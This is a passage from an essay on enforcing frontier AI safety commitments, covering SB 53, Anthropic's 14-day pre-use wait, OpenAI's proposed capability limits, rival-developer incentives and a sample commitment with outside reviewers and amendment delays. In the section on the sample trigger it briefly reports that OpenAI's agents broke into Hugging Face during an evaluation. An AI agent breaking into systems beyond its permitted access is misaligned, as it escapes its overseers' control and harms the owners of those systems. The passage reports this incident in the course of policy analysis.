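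Even with full access, evaluators could only report what they saw. Amodei compares their role to bank supervision, but bank examiners are backed by a regulator that can give orders, and he wants one for AI too. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that, under his proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

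| Enforcer | What it can see | Can it stop a release? | Who can weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | What managers show it | Yes | Shareholders |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports and outside reviews | Only indirectly, or by withholding approval in some cases | A large majority of stockholders |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the agreed scope covers | No | The company |
| Regulator under Amodei's plan | Test results and audits | Yes | The legislature |

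A regulator is the only one of these that could also hold back a rival. But its officials may know less than the evaluators do, and a government that wants to win an international race may press them to approve a model. It would help if the regulator had evaluators who reported directly to it.

### Changing the promise

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

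The law therefore makes breaking a framework riskier than changing it. To amend its framework, a company only has to publish the change and give reasons, which are the two weakest ways to make a commitment hard to escape. Under that rule, a company can loosen its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish its reasons three weeks later. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

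A better rule would let stricter terms take effect at once and make looser ones wait. Similarly, under the US constitution, members of Congress can vote to raise their pay, but the rise can't take effect until after the next House election. An AI company could promise that looser terms will never apply to a model already in training. Its managers could still correct a bad rule for later models, but they couldn't loosen it to release the one they were impatient to sell.

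### What do fourteen days buy?

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models and lets a qualified agency extend the wait.

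The wait is meant to slow the process by which AI systems improve their successors. It isn't a cooling-off period like Nora's, because competitive pressure won't fade in two weeks or in ninety days. Suppose the next model needs 120 days of research at the old speed, and researchers continue at that speed during the wait. The table shows how long the research takes if the new model makes them twice as fast or ten times as fast.

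| Speed with the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 | 67 | 90 | 105 |
| 10 times | 12 | 25 | 66 | 93 |

If a model doubles the speed of research, Anthropic's two-week wait adds only a week to the time needed to build the next one. If research goes ten times as fast, the wait roughly doubles that time. However much a model speeds up research, people get two weeks to test it before it helps to build another, which may not be long enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

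The exemption is a weak point because a tool for finding errors in training code could count as either safety work or capability work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which is which. Amodei also presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end the wait whenever it likes.

### Bad judgment and careless rivals

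A developer may want to bind itself because it expects its own managers to reason badly near a release, or because it trusts their judgment but fears that careless rivals will overtake it if it waits. These fears call for different commitments.

Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both wait and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A developer that promises to wait whatever its rival does gives the rival a reason to rush, since the rival then gets 4 instead of 3. If it promises to wait only as long as its rival does, and can respond quickly, the rival gets 1 by rushing and 3 by waiting. The conditional promise is better here, but each developer has to know what the other is doing.

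That promise offers little protection against a developer's own bad judgment. Managers who are desperate to release a model will easily persuade themselves that a rival has broken the terms. Someone else should therefore decide whether the condition still holds.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, is mainly about rivals. It calls for developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind.

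Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). So far the proposal has a purpose and part of a trigger, but no one to enforce it.

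OpenAI would rely on an agreement among developers, while Amodei wants a law. An agreement could come sooner and might reach companies outside American jurisdiction. But the developers who signed it could loosen it together, just when they were all most eager to proceed. Competition law may also make rivals cautious about agreeing to hold back products. A law avoids both problems in the United States, though it can't bind a foreign developer that doesn't operate there.

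### A sample commitment

A company could start with an unconditional commitment to guard against its own lapses. The numbers here are only examples.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Before wide internal use or public release, an outside laboratory measures the model's perplexity and tests it for dangerous abilities. If any result passes a published limit, the company needs a safety case. |
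| Enforcer | Three outside reviewers with employee-level access judge the safety case within 45 days. A nonprofit appoints them for fixed terms and can sue to stop a release they haven't approved. |
| Override | Two reviewers and a majority of independent trustees can allow limited use for up to 30 days, if an outside agency confirms an emergency in which the model would help. A rival's release doesn't count as an emergency. |
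| Amendment delay | Stricter terms apply at once. Looser terms apply 180 days after the company publishes them with its reasons, and never to a model already in training. |
| Expiry | The commitment ends after two years unless the company renews it. Models already under review still need approval. |

The company makes this promise to the nonprofit, so it can't cancel it on its own, as Schelling's smoker could. Because a court might refuse to block a release, the company should also pay a deposit, as the Philippine smokers did, and forfeit the money if it breaks the promise. The deposit would have to be very large for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

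The company could add a clause under which it accepts a lower capability limit once its closest rivals do. The nonprofit would decide whether the rivals had kept to the limit.

**A false alarm** can happen when the company improves its training data and perplexity falls past the limit, although the model has no new dangerous abilities. The company then has to write a safety case, but it can be short if the other tests are clearly negative. A review might take ten days. The greater danger is overcautious reviewers, because people would blame them for a disaster but hardly notice a needless delay. Three false alarms a year, at 45 days each, would add up to 135 days of delay and give managers a strong reason to look for loopholes. Reviewers who refuse to approve a release should have to state what evidence would change their minds.

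If a competitor launches a similar model with weaker safeguards, the managers may argue that waiting no longer makes anyone safer. They may be right, but they foresaw this argument when they signed, so it doesn't free them from the commitment. A 45-day review would hurt most companies but not ruin them. If nobody could make an adequate safety case for years, the company would probably publish looser terms and start training another model under them six months later. It might also pass off the old model as new by renaming it, like Posner and Vermeule's shmicycle, so the reviewers should decide what counts as a new model. The commitment could delay a determined company by months and deprive it of one model, but it couldn't permanently stop the company from competing.

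Suppose there is a real emergency in which criminals are using another company's model to break into hospital networks, and the unreleased model could find the weaknesses before the criminals do. Once a security agency confirms the attacks, the reviewers and trustees can let the hospitals' defenders use the model for 30 days. The model stays closed to the public, much as Ulysses could stay tied to the mast while his crew steered around a reef. This works only if the people who must agree can meet within hours, so they need deputies and a rehearsed procedure.

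The draft's trigger would also have come too late for one emergency, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release or wide internal use. Amodei's proposal for a risk assessment when training begins would cover more of that period, but it would interrupt research more often.

### What should stay open to discretion?

Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should treat early safety commitments like early versions of a product, publishing them before they are polished and improving them often. A mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop. On this view, a six-month delay before loosening a rule could keep a beginner's mistake in force for that long. This could easily happen, since a limit based only on the perplexity scores would have missed years of progress in reasoning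 models.

Companies also used their discretion in 2026 to stop work for reasons that no earlier rule had listed. A company bound by the sample commitment could still pause whenever it liked, because the commitment sets only a minimum. Discretion is therefore an advantage only when it would be right to release a model sooner than the commitment allows. There may be many such occasions, for example if a model could speed up medical research or if a careful developer would lose its influence by waiting. Keeping discretion could be the better choice if the reviewers knew much less than the company or refused nearly everything.

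Karnofsky suggested that critics pay less attention to how rigorous a framework is and more to how often companies revise it and whether they resolve the questions it leaves open. A company can revise its framework and resolve those questions without keeping the final decision for itself. If it doesn't know which safeguards will be adequate in two years, it can leave the technical standard open but commit now to who will judge the safeguards.
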